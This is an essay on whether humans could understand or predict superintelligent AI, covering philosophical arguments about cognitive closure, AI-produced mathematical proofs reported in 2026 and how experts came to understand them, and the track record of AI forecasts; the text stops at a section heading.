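Several philosophers and linguists have argued that human minds must have limits of this sort. The philosopher Colin McGinn named the condition "cognitive closure" in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is closed to an idea if its ways of forming concepts can never reach that idea, however long it tries. What is closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, and what is closed to a monkey may be open to us. McGinn thought humans were closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness, and argued for this roughly as follows:

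1. Some natural property of the brain explains consciousness.
2. Looking inward shows us our experiences, but not the brain that produces them.
3. Looking at a brain shows us cells and signals arranged in space, but never an experience.
4. When scientists infer things they can't see, they extend the kinds of things they can see, so studying brains will only ever lead them to more things of that kind.
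5. Humans have no other route to the property, so they will never find it.

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett replied that the comparison with animals fails. A monkey isn't baffled by electrons, because it can't understand the question. Humans do understand the question about consciousness, and Dennett saw no reason why a language that can express the question couldn't also express the answer. This weakens McGinn's case but doesn't refute it, because a question can be much simpler than its answer. A five-year-old can ask why the Sun shines but can't follow the nuclear physics that explains it. The fourth step of McGinn's argument is more doubtful, because physicists routinely work with quantum states, which are not much like anything they have seen.

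The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a more general distinction in the 1970s between problems, which people have some idea how to approach, and mysteries, which may lie outside human abilities. He often illustrates it with rats, which can learn complicated mazes but will never learn one in which the correct turns are at the prime-numbered junctions. Chomsky argued that the structure that makes any biological capacity powerful also limits it. For example, the genes that lead an embryo to grow arms also prevent it from growing wings. If people owe their talent for science to their biology, some true theories will probably be outside the range of that talent.

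The maze is less discouraging for humans than it looks. People can't sense primes either, and many would take junction 91 for a prime until they worked out that it is 7 times 13. They can get through the maze because someone invented arithmetic and taught it to them. Chomsky's distinction between problems and mysteries is also hard to apply, because a person who is stuck can't tell a mystery from a very hard problem.

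He made another point that seems more relevant to life after a singularity. Isaac Newton considered it absurd that one body could pull on another across empty space. Later physicists never made the idea feel natural, but settled for a theory they could understand and use. People might similarly learn to work with a superintelligence's equations while the world those equations describe makes no sense to them.

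Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology, thought that any serious theory of the mind implies that there are thoughts we aren't equipped to think. In his own theory, a child learns what "green" means by guessing which color the word refers to and testing the guess, so the child must already be able to think of that color. People can learn words for their basic concepts and combine those concepts, but they can't learn new basic ones. If so, people would never be able to understand an idea that can't be built from the basic concepts they were born with.

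The psychologist Susan Carey disputes this in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), citing how children learn to count. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five" without knowing what the words mean. Over the next year or so they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three". After that they suddenly work out that each word means one more than the word before. Carey thinks they have acquired a concept they previously had no means of expressing. Her critics reply that children couldn't have worked this out unless they already had the idea of "one more". Even if the critics are right, a fixed stock of basic concepts may not restrict us much, since computers can store any book or film using only two symbols.

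In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked readers to imagine that no human ever developed beyond the mental age of nine. These people could talk and learn a good deal about the world, but they would never understand the equations of electromagnetism, even though the equations would still be true. If one of them suspected that some truths were beyond them all, they would be right. Nagel asked why we should be confident that we aren't in the same position compared with some cleverer kind of being.

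Nagel's story shows that closure is possible, but not that humans are closed to anything in particular. He also takes for granted that the nine-year-olds would never learn. Real nine-year-olds can't do advanced physics partly because they have had only a few years of school and get bored. A society of them that kept writing down its discoveries for ten thousand years might get further than he assumed.

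Nagel pointed out in 1974 that someone could know everything about a bat's sonar and still not know how it feels to be a bat. Superhuman minds may well have experiences we can't imagine. But we can't imagine a bat's experiences either, and zoologists still understand a great deal about what bats do and why.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues that humans can understand any explanation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls humans "universal explainers". His argument begins with Alan Turing's discovery that one machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil, unlimited paper and enough time can do the same, so no computer will compute anything that is beyond humans in principle. Deutsch thinks that, similarly, a mind that can create new explanations can create any explanation. A superintelligence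 could be faster than us and remember more, but people could make up the difference with their own computers. He thinks that claiming other beings could understand things we never could is an appeal to the supernatural.

If Deutsch is right, Vinge's "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind rather than a faster one, doesn't exist. But Turing's discovery guarantees only that humans can run any program, and someone can run a program without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle illustrated this in 1980 with a person who knows no Chinese and sits in a room, answering notes in Chinese by following an English rulebook. The answers are perfect, but the person understands none of them. Searle was arguing that computers don't understand what they process. His example is also a problem for Deutsch's view, because a person could correctly work through a superintelligence's program by hand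 and learn nothing about what the superintelligence was thinking.

So Deutsch needs the extra claim that people can come to understand whatever they can compute. His best evidence is the history of science. Human brains evolved to help our ancestors find food and get along with their neighbors, yet people have used them to explain why stars shine and how life evolved, neither of which our ancestors' lives required. This suggests that humans can understand a great deal. It can't show that they can understand everything, because if there are ideas that no human can think, the history of science couldn't include them.

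### Could anyone recognize an untranslatable idea?

The philosopher Donald Davidson made a different argument against closure in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He was responding to scholars who held that different cultures, or scientists before and after a scientific revolution, have conceptual frameworks so different that neither side can translate the other. Davidson noticed that these scholars always went on to describe the foreign framework in English, and he asked whether a complete failure of translation makes sense.

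Suppose a creature has a language that we can't translate at all. For the language to express a rival way of understanding the world, much of what the creature says must be true. But we use translation to understand what it means for a sentence to be true. The German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. We have nothing to put after "if and only if" for a sentence that nobody can translate. Davidson concluded that we can't make sense of a language that is mostly true and wholly untranslatable, and that nothing could show us that the creature's noises were a language at all. Translation can fail in places, but people can identify those places only because they share most of their beliefs with the speaker.

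Vinge similarly thought that, in extreme cases, humans might not recognize a superhuman creation as an intelligence and might take it for "just another force of nature". Such a mind would be unintelligible, but people would deal with it as they deal with the weather, by looking for patterns.

Nagel used his example of the nine-year-olds to argue against Davidson. A nine-year-old Davidson could use the same argument to conclude that a physics his people couldn't translate made no sense, and he would be wrong. Davidson had also considered a case with an interpreter, in which we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians tell us that they can translate Plutonian, which we can't. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating.

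AI might provide a good answer to his question. A superintelligence could speak fluent English and report that some of its reasoning can't be translated into English. If it used that reasoning to design engines that kept working, people would have evidence that it was thinking about something real.

Davidson's argument therefore counts most against the goldfish comparison. A goldfish understands nothing we say, but any machine that people could recognize as talking to them would share many beliefs with them, and they would understand much of what it said. The argument still allows for a machine that people could understand on most topics but find impossible to follow on a few, which might be the ones that matter most.

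### A trillion steps

Both sides of this debate are mainly arguing about what humans could understand in principle, with no limit on time. In practice people die. Suppose that a superintelligence has designed a new kind of power station, and that the shortest full explanation of why it is safe has a trillion steps. Each step is easy, and a reader takes one second over it. Someone who never slept would need

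10^12 seconds ÷ 31,557,600 seconds per year ≈ 31,700 years.

An explanation with a trillion steps would be too long for any human to understand, even if humans could understand every idea in it. Someone who read one step per second, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would get through 7.2 million steps a year and need about 3,500 forty-year careers to finish.

A real proof from 2016 is even longer. The computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether whole numbers can each be colored red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same color. This is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for those from 1 to 7,825. A schoolchild can understand this result, but the proof, which a computer produced by working through an enormous number of cases, takes up about 200 terabytes. A person reading one character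 per second would need more than six million years to finish it. People know that the coloring fails at 7,825, but the proof gives them no simple reason why, and nobody knows whether a short proof exists.

Hanson pointed out that groups already understand things that none of their members understands. If the superintelligence wrote out all trillion steps, a million readers could each check a million of them in about seven working weeks. This would show whether the explanation is correct, and a computer could do it for less money. But each reader would have seen only a millionth of the explanation. Many people would say that the group still doesn't understand the power station, though that depends on what understanding means.

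If the steps really can't be shortened, the superintelligence has only the steps too, so it wouldn't understand the explanation in any deeper way. A machine that does a trillion steps per second would get through the explanation in one second, but it would find no idea in it that we had missed. Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* treats this kind of computational irreducibility as a hard limit on any attempt to "solve science".

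Explanations are useful because most of the world can be described without listing every detail. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, argues that any mind with limited memory and energy has to lump different observations together, because it will hardly ever see exactly the same thing twice. For example, there are 2^100 possible pictures made of 100 black or white dots, or about 10^30. If all were equally likely and someone saw one every second for 80 years, the chance of any picture appearing twice would be about 2.5 in a trillion. A mind that treated each picture as unique could never learn what usually follows what. To learn this, a mind has to group the pictures, for example into those that look like a face and those that don't, and these groups are its concepts.

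A larger mind could use finer groups. It might sort patients by the way ten thousand measurements interact, and find this as natural as we find "tall" and "short". This suggests that an idea could be short by the machine's standards but have too many connected parts for a person to hold in mind at once, which is a more worrying possibility than the trillion easy steps. The human limit is surprisingly low. In 2005 the psychologist Graeme Halford and three colleagues asked academics and graduate students to interpret graphs showing how several factors combine to affect a result. People coped with three factors and found four hard. With five they did no better than chance, even though the graphs were in front of them.

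People usually get around this limit by treating several parts as one. A driver thinks of "the engine" and ignores the pistons. This works when the parts form separate groups that affect one another in only a few ways. Most machines that humans design have such groups because their designers have the same limit. A superintelligence would not need them. Its designs might work very well and have no parts that anyone could think about separately, unless its makers insisted that it build things people could understand.

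Deutsch's point about computers helps somewhat here. People could ask the machine for a simplified account, or ask about particular parts. They would then understand the power station about as well as most patients understand their operation, and would have to trust that nothing important was missing. So how much people still understand may depend less on the ultimate limits of the mind than on how much time they spend, and on whether the machines are honest and good at teaching.

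### Could AI be confined to human ideas?

Everything so far assumes that AI will have ideas that are new to humans, but Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind think it may not. They list an "abstraction barrier" among the things that could slow progress toward superintelligence. Present systems learn mostly from text written by people, who have already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. The systems are excellent at absorbing and recombining these concepts, but they may be unable to form new ones from raw observations, as people did over thousands of years. In that case AI would be superhuman only in speed and memory, and humans could in principle have had its ideas.

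The paper credits the hypothesis to one of its authors, Alexander Lerchner. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), he argues that computation requires an "experiencing" agent to decide which physical states count as which symbols. Lerchner accepts that a program can sort images by color and find what the red ones have in common. But he says that without the experience of red, the program has found only a dense region in its data, not a concept.

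Lerchner's paper is about whether machines can be conscious, and it would take much more argument to show a limit on what they can discover. Suppose a program finds a dense region in medical data that no doctor has noticed, and uses it to predict which patients will recover. Lerchner might deny that the program has a concept of the new disease, but doctors would still learn about the disease from the program.

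Experiments give the hypothesis only slight support. *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?* (2026) reports that image classifiers did well on a specially constructed task when the images were small, but above a critical size their accuracy collapsed to about 50 percent, the same as guessing. The paper presents this as evidence for the barrier, but failure on one artificial task is weak evidence about systems with other training. Evidence against the hypothesis comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, so human concepts can't have confined it. But the rules of a board game determine who has won, whereas testing new concepts about nature requires waiting for experiments.

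Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would have no calculus, law of gravity or theory of electromagnetism. They are surely right, but no human did this in one go either. People took more than two centuries to get from Newton's *Principia* to general relativity, and they had telescopes and laboratories.

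Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has proposed an easier version as a test for AGI. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Most of what the theory needed was already known by 1911. Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. A system that passed would have made a major discovery in physics, but a defender of the barrier could still say that it had only combined existing concepts.

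The test is difficult to run properly. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't reliably work, so researchers have to train one from scratch on old documents. One of the largest of these models, Talkie, was trained on 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words, all published before 1930. That cutoff is too late for Hassabis's test, because the training text includes 15 years of writing about general relativity. The training set is also small. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, nearly 60 times as many, so a historical model might fail just because it was trained on too little text.

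Later knowledge can also get into the training data, for example through a modern introduction to an old book. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check that uses questions about 2,344 historical events. If a model can answer questions about events after its cutoff, later text has leaked into its training data. Failing those questions suggests the data is clean only if the model can answer questions about earlier events, since a model that had learned no history would fail them too.

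Passing Hassabis's test would be strong evidence that AI can go well beyond what it has read, but it wouldn't show that AI can have ideas humans can't understand, because thousands of students learn general relativity every year.

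## Could experts foresee and understand what AI has discovered so far?

AI systems have already made discoveries that aren't in any textbook. Each one is a small test of Vinge's claim, because we can ask whether experts expected it and whether they could understand it after seeing it. The first famous case comes from Go.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Professionals had learned not to do this so early, because it lets the opponent take secure territory along the edge. One of AlphaGo's networks, trained on human games, estimated that the chance of a human choosing the move was about one in 10,000. Some commentators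 thought the move was a mistake, and Lee took more than ten minutes to respond.

The stone later helped in fighting elsewhere on the board, and professionals could explain what it did. They soon began to copy the program's style. Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), used a Go program to grade 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had hardly changed for decades, but it rose soon after superhuman programs appeared, and players tried new moves more often. Some of the gain may come from memorizing the programs' openings, which takes little understanding.

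Schut and colleagues tested experts' understanding more directly in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). AlphaZero had learned chess without studying human games, and they searched its internal activity for patterns that marked the positions where it followed a particular plan. They kept only patterns that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kinds. All four scored higher on the new puzzles than on the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

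So people can learn at least some ideas that a machine found on its own. But only four players took part, and without a comparison group we can't rule out that the second set of puzzles was easier. The researchers had also discarded every pattern that the weaker program couldn't learn, and people may not be able to learn those either.

### Wrong guesses in 2026

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this by constructing arrangements in which the number of such pairs grows faster than he conjectured. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that people probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture.

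Experts could follow the disproof once they saw it. The model had used known tools from a distant field. The mathematician Thomas Bloom told colleagues that his surprise was "dampened slightly" when he learned that the result was a disproof, and dampened further when he saw the construction. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* also quotes Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers as saying he would have accepted the work for a leading journal "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it.

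In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026) recalls suggesting in May that such results might remain rare. OpenAI solved ten more open problems in August. On September 1, Gasarch told Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who writes the blog Computational Complexity with him, that he would write about AI and mathematics once AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. They agreed that this might not happen for a while, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on September 8.

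Two weeks later, Auffinger (2026) wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* that none of us can predict where we will be even three months from now. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts two weeks after that.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". A solver must decide whether any choice of values meets every condition. With n variables, there are 2^n choices to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles, for some constant c greater than zero. If so, clever methods can reduce the exponent, but each extra variable still multiplies the work by a fixed factor.

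Most specialists believed the hypothesis. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow admitted that nobody could be completely confident of a stronger version, but he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published a note he had written two years earlier, which calls the hypothesis "widely believed". His reasons were that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods and that he thought it was true, though he wished there were stronger evidence.

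In the same note, Gasarch expressed confidence in two similar conjectures. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero. The obvious improvement on trying every triple takes about n^2 steps, and experts thought no method could lower the exponent. In October an Anthropic model supplied the crucial idea for a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a list of a million numbers, this would save about 1 percent of the steps, ignoring constant factors. The other conjecture, about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, was disproved in the same way. Gasarch had also expected the Unique Games Conjecture to be true, and it was, so he gave himself one out of four.

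OpenAI announced its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 26, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model discovered the result. It had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. OpenAI's method takes about 2^(nf) steps, where f shrinks as the puzzle grows:

f = log log n / √(log n), times a constant.

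Suppose the constant is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2. At n = 2^16, or about 65,000 variables, f is 4/4 = 1, and the method saves nothing. At n = 2^256, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe, f is 8/16, or one half. Because f eventually drops below any fixed c, the hypothesis is false.

Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, with its real constants, the algorithm just tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. So although specialists were wrong about the theorem, what they had told engineers about real puzzles still holds.

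Experts quickly came to understand the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026), published in Computational Complexity on October 28, already pointed to two follow-up proofs, by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, which gave up some of the algorithm's speed to simplify the argument. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study the original. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and approaches. By then, Siggy, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, had outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026).

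### "Some alien craziness"

The Unique Games Conjecture is about systems of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, as if on a clock with p hours. For example, one equation might require x to be three hours ahead of y. Subhash Khot conjectured that even if some assignment satisfies 99 percent of the equations, finding one that satisfies 1 percent is NP-hard. A fast method for this task would then give fast methods for many problems, including 3-SAT, that most experts think have none.

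Experts disagreed about whether the conjecture was true, and they were bad at predicting when someone would settle it. In 2006 Gasarch expected a proof by 2011. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which turned out to be right, but by January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years, as he admits in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026). OpenAI's October release included the proof.

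Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009 and never doubted it. On the night of the release, she sent her first impressions to her husband, Scott Aaronson, who published them (Aaronson, 2026). She said that the manuscript read like the work of someone on psychedelics and that nobody could read it without AI help. The manuscript centered on a code, a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a checker can test it by looking at only a few places. She knew the codes that people had tried, and she called this one "completely new" and "bizarre", and its recursive construction "some alien craziness".

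This is about as close as any expert has come to describing an AI discovery in Vinge's terms, but it was a first impression. Moshkovitz spent the next three weeks studying the proof with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and others, as well as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By the end of October she could teach other specialists what had looked alien on October 6. She had given two talks on the proof in Berkeley and was preparing a two-hour version for Austin. She had a name for the new code, "Hadamard with a noise test", after the Hadamard code, which theorists had used for decades. She had also picked out parts of the proof she found interesting in themselves, such as a simple quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one.

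The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture followed a similar course in November. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. The Quantum Insider reported that a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run. Two experts had conjectured the result years before, so the theorem was no surprise. The proof came with a Lean certificate, and Aaronson reported that human experts had since worked through and understood it.

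OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, got a more formal review. The proof establishes that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. Lean had already checked the proof when OpenAI released it on October 26, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues also criticized OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier human work behind the proof. To make that criticism, the reviewers had to understand at least where the proof's ideas came from.

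Experts can correctly expect a result without foreseeing when it will be proved. Most mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, partly because computers had confirmed it in more than twelve trillion cases. A proof made with AI came in November, but in early October Aaronson could still imagine skeptics dismissing AI's results on the grounds that there was "still no Riemann Hypothesis!"

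### Could anyone have said which problems would fall?

OpenAI's October release is the closest thing to a large test. The model tried about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt, and solved or made progress on 372. Aaronson reports that it used about three hours of heavy computing per problem solved. Someone who knew the success rate in advance could have given every problem a 9.3 percent chance, but that forecast would not have helped them predict which problems the model would solve or make progress on.

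A better forecaster would have given the 372 problems higher chances than the others. To test whether anyone could do this, we would need forecasts for each problem, written down before the run. Mathematicians' reactions suggest that even specialists would have struggled, but this evidence is weaker because people remember their expectations selectively.

One of the solved problems concerns sets of whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity. Erdős conjectured that every such set contains evenly spaced sequences (such as 5, 11, 17, 23) of any length. Thomas Bloom and Olof Sisask proved this for sequences of three numbers in 2020, and OpenAI's proof covers every length. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, says he had thought people might manage four, but anything longer was out of reach.

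Gasarch misjudged the method on another problem. Suppose you want to color every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that this takes at least four colors and at most seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey raised the minimum to five by finding a network of 1,581 points that needs five colors. When Gasarch heard that OpenAI had raised it to six, he assumed that the model had searched for a bigger network. It had instead proved that if any five-coloring existed, an especially well-behaved one would too, and that no well-behaved one exists. Others had studied such colorings, but nobody had used them to settle the question for all colorings.

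Earlier models' performance on a problem is also a poor guide to what later models can do. Henry Yuen, a specialist in quantum computing, left a question open in a 2016 paper. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he says that he tried GPT 5.5 on it and that it made little progress. About a month later, OpenAI had a proof.

Forecasters did better on the hardest problems. In *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow pointed out that none of the October results brings anyone closer to settling P versus NP. A month later, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he wrote that he had given up predicting what AI will prove next, but he immediately predicted that AI won't find the new techniques for P versus NP on its own and that the new 3-SAT algorithm will never beat the standard practical method.

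Klainerman thinks AI does well where mathematicians have already formulated the question, developed the concepts and published many methods to combine. This helps explain AI's successes, but it can't be used to predict which of the 4,000 problems AI would solve, because all of them were already formulated and nobody can tell from a problem's statement whether existing methods are enough. Gasarch adds that ten years of failure by AI wouldn't show that existing methods are insufficient, since AI may never try every connection between different parts of mathematics.

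### Checked but not understood

Even after Lean has checked a proof, someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Lean will therefore accept a valid proof that two different natural numbers can have a difference of zero, although this is false for subtraction as most people know it.

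Gasarch considers this a bigger worry than bugs in Lean itself. People can address it by reading the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. Szeider did this for the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that OpenAI's formal statement was correct, although its limit on the number of steps was slightly weaker than the paper's.

The steps of a proof that are easy for a person can also be very different from those that are easy to formalize in Lean. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a proof whose only hard part, for a human, is an argument about probabilities. Claude could formalize that part without much trouble. The difficulty was showing that a simple computer can combine a few strings of bits in a reasonable time, a fact so obvious that Fortnow hadn't mentioned it when he explained the proof a year earlier.

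A proof that passes all these checks may still leave people with no idea why the theorem is true. This was already the case long before AI. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls that in 1985 his advisor, Michael Sipser, asked him to read a manuscript by Håstad. After many hours, Fortnow felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He only really understood the result years later, after he and a colleague had written a different proof.

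Klainerman illustrates the difference with two early nineteenth-century mathematicians. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula with roots can solve equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained which equations have such a solution by studying the symmetries among an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but they use Galois's ideas everywhere. Klainerman thinks people as well as machines produce proofs of Abel's sort. He and his colleagues took well over two thousand pages to prove the stability of black holes, and he can think of no more important goal than a shorter proof that shows why it works.

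Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a view now common among mathematicians, that proofs were always a stand-in for the real aim, human understanding. The stand-in worked because a person who found a proof nearly always understood something new. Now that machines can produce proofs without anyone understanding them, he wants universities to give credit for "motivated explanations" as well. Aaronson quotes a comparison from the magazine *Quanta*, in which someone teleports you to the top of a mountain in fog. You don't know how the peak connects to other mountains and can't help anyone else reach it.

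Aaronson is optimistic that people can understand any one AI proof if they care enough, and the Unique Games proof supports this. The number of proofs is a bigger problem. Moshkovitz and her colleagues needed about three weeks to work through one. At that pace, one group would need more than 20 years for 372 results. Many groups can work at once and most of the proofs are probably easier, so mathematicians may well catch up with the October release. But Genewein and colleagues expect that within years almost anyone may be able to launch such a run for a few dollars. Klainerman already complains that AI can write papers much faster than mathematicians can understand them.

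AI can also speed up explanation. Fortnow asked Claude for a more readable version of the Unique Games proof and got one. Whether this lets people keep up depends on how much of the time goes into writing explanations, which a machine can do in minutes, rather than into people thinking them through.

### Why mathematics may be a favorable case

Everyone can agree on what a mathematical question means, and Lean can confirm an answer before anyone understands it. Mathematicians could therefore spend October studying strange proofs without first deciding whether to trust them. If an AI system proposed a new way to run an economy, nobody could check it this way. People would have to understand the proposal, trust it, or try it and wait for the results.

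The systems behind the 2026 results also learned from human mathematics, which makes it less surprising that humans could follow the results. Yuen was gratified to find that the solution to his problem starts where his own paper left off. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said of the result on Erdős's points that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". If AI is confined to human concepts, as the abstraction barrier would imply, we can't learn from these cases whether people would understand a mind that isn't. AlphaZero wasn't confined to human concepts, but the grandmasters studied only ideas that researchers had already found to be teachable.

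Experts had strong reasons to work through the proofs that people have explained so far, so these proofs are not a random sample either. Moshkovitz had worked on her problem for 17 years, and hundreds of other results relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Even so, when Anthropic's refutation appeared, the website that hosts it described human understanding of it as "some parts". People may take much longer to try to understand less famous results.

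## How accurate have forecasts of AI been?

Few of the mathematicians whom AI surprised in 2026 had written down a probability beforehand, so nobody can measure how wrong they were. But other people have published dated or numerical forecasts of AI since the 1950s, and many can now be checked. These are an easier test than the one Vinge had in mind, because people were still driving events when the forecasts came due.

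A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score. You write the forecast as a probability between 0 and 1, count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square the difference:

- You gave 90 percent and it happened: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- You gave 90 percent and it didn't happen: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

A forecaster's score is the average over all their forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Exaggerating one's confidence worsens the expected score. If an event has a 70 percent chance, a forecaster who says 70 percent can expect to score 0.21, while one who says 100 percent can expect 0.30.

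Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is a separate matter. Measuring it takes many forecasts, such as the thousands that weather forecasters make. The arrival of the first AGI is a single event, so it can't show on its own whether forecasts of it were well calibrated.

### Dates for thinking machines

One of the earliest forecasts to give a date came from the American historian Henry Adams. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that Adams noticed how regularly coal production doubled, turned this into a "Law of Acceleration", and extended the law to thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. His arithmetic also allowed 1921, but progress did not become infinite in either year.

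Early predictions about computers mostly expected progress too soon. In 1950 Turing expected that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner 30 percent of the time in a five-minute typed conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found in 2024 that people took GPT-4 for a human in 54 percent of such conversations, so Turing's forecast came true about two decades late. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but they still can't.

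Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, reviewed many predicted dates for human-level AI. They found no sign that the dates were converging and no visible difference between the predictions of experts and non-experts. Credentials were sometimes even misleading. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, knew more about the subject than anyone, but they were wildly wrong about how much they could hope to achieve in one summer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider whom AI researchers disliked, predicted their difficulties much better. Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that forecasts based on an explicit model tend to be more accurate than those based on judgment, even if the model only extends a trend that nobody can explain.

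Vinge's window for superhuman intelligence, 2005 to 2030, has four years left. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028 since about 2011. In November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI", roughly a system that can do the mental work people typically can, at more than 50 percent before 2028, with 65 percent as a provisional figure. His forecast has barely changed in 15 years, while many other forecasters have changed theirs a great deal. The 65 percent forecast will score 0.12 if Minimal AGI arrives before 2028 and 0.42 if it doesn't, but neither result would show whether he is well calibrated.

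AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. It moved only one year earlier between the first two surveys, then 13 years earlier in the third, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Good forecasters revise their dates in response to news, but a revision this large shows that the earlier consensus had left the date very uncertain.

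Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 for when machines would be able to do every task better than people, and 2116 for when they would be able to do every occupation. A machine that could do the first could also do the second, so the dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. The surveys' narrower questions are more useful for checking accuracy. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to write high-school essays as well as students by 2026, and ChatGPT could do it by the end of 2022.

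### The tournament of 2022

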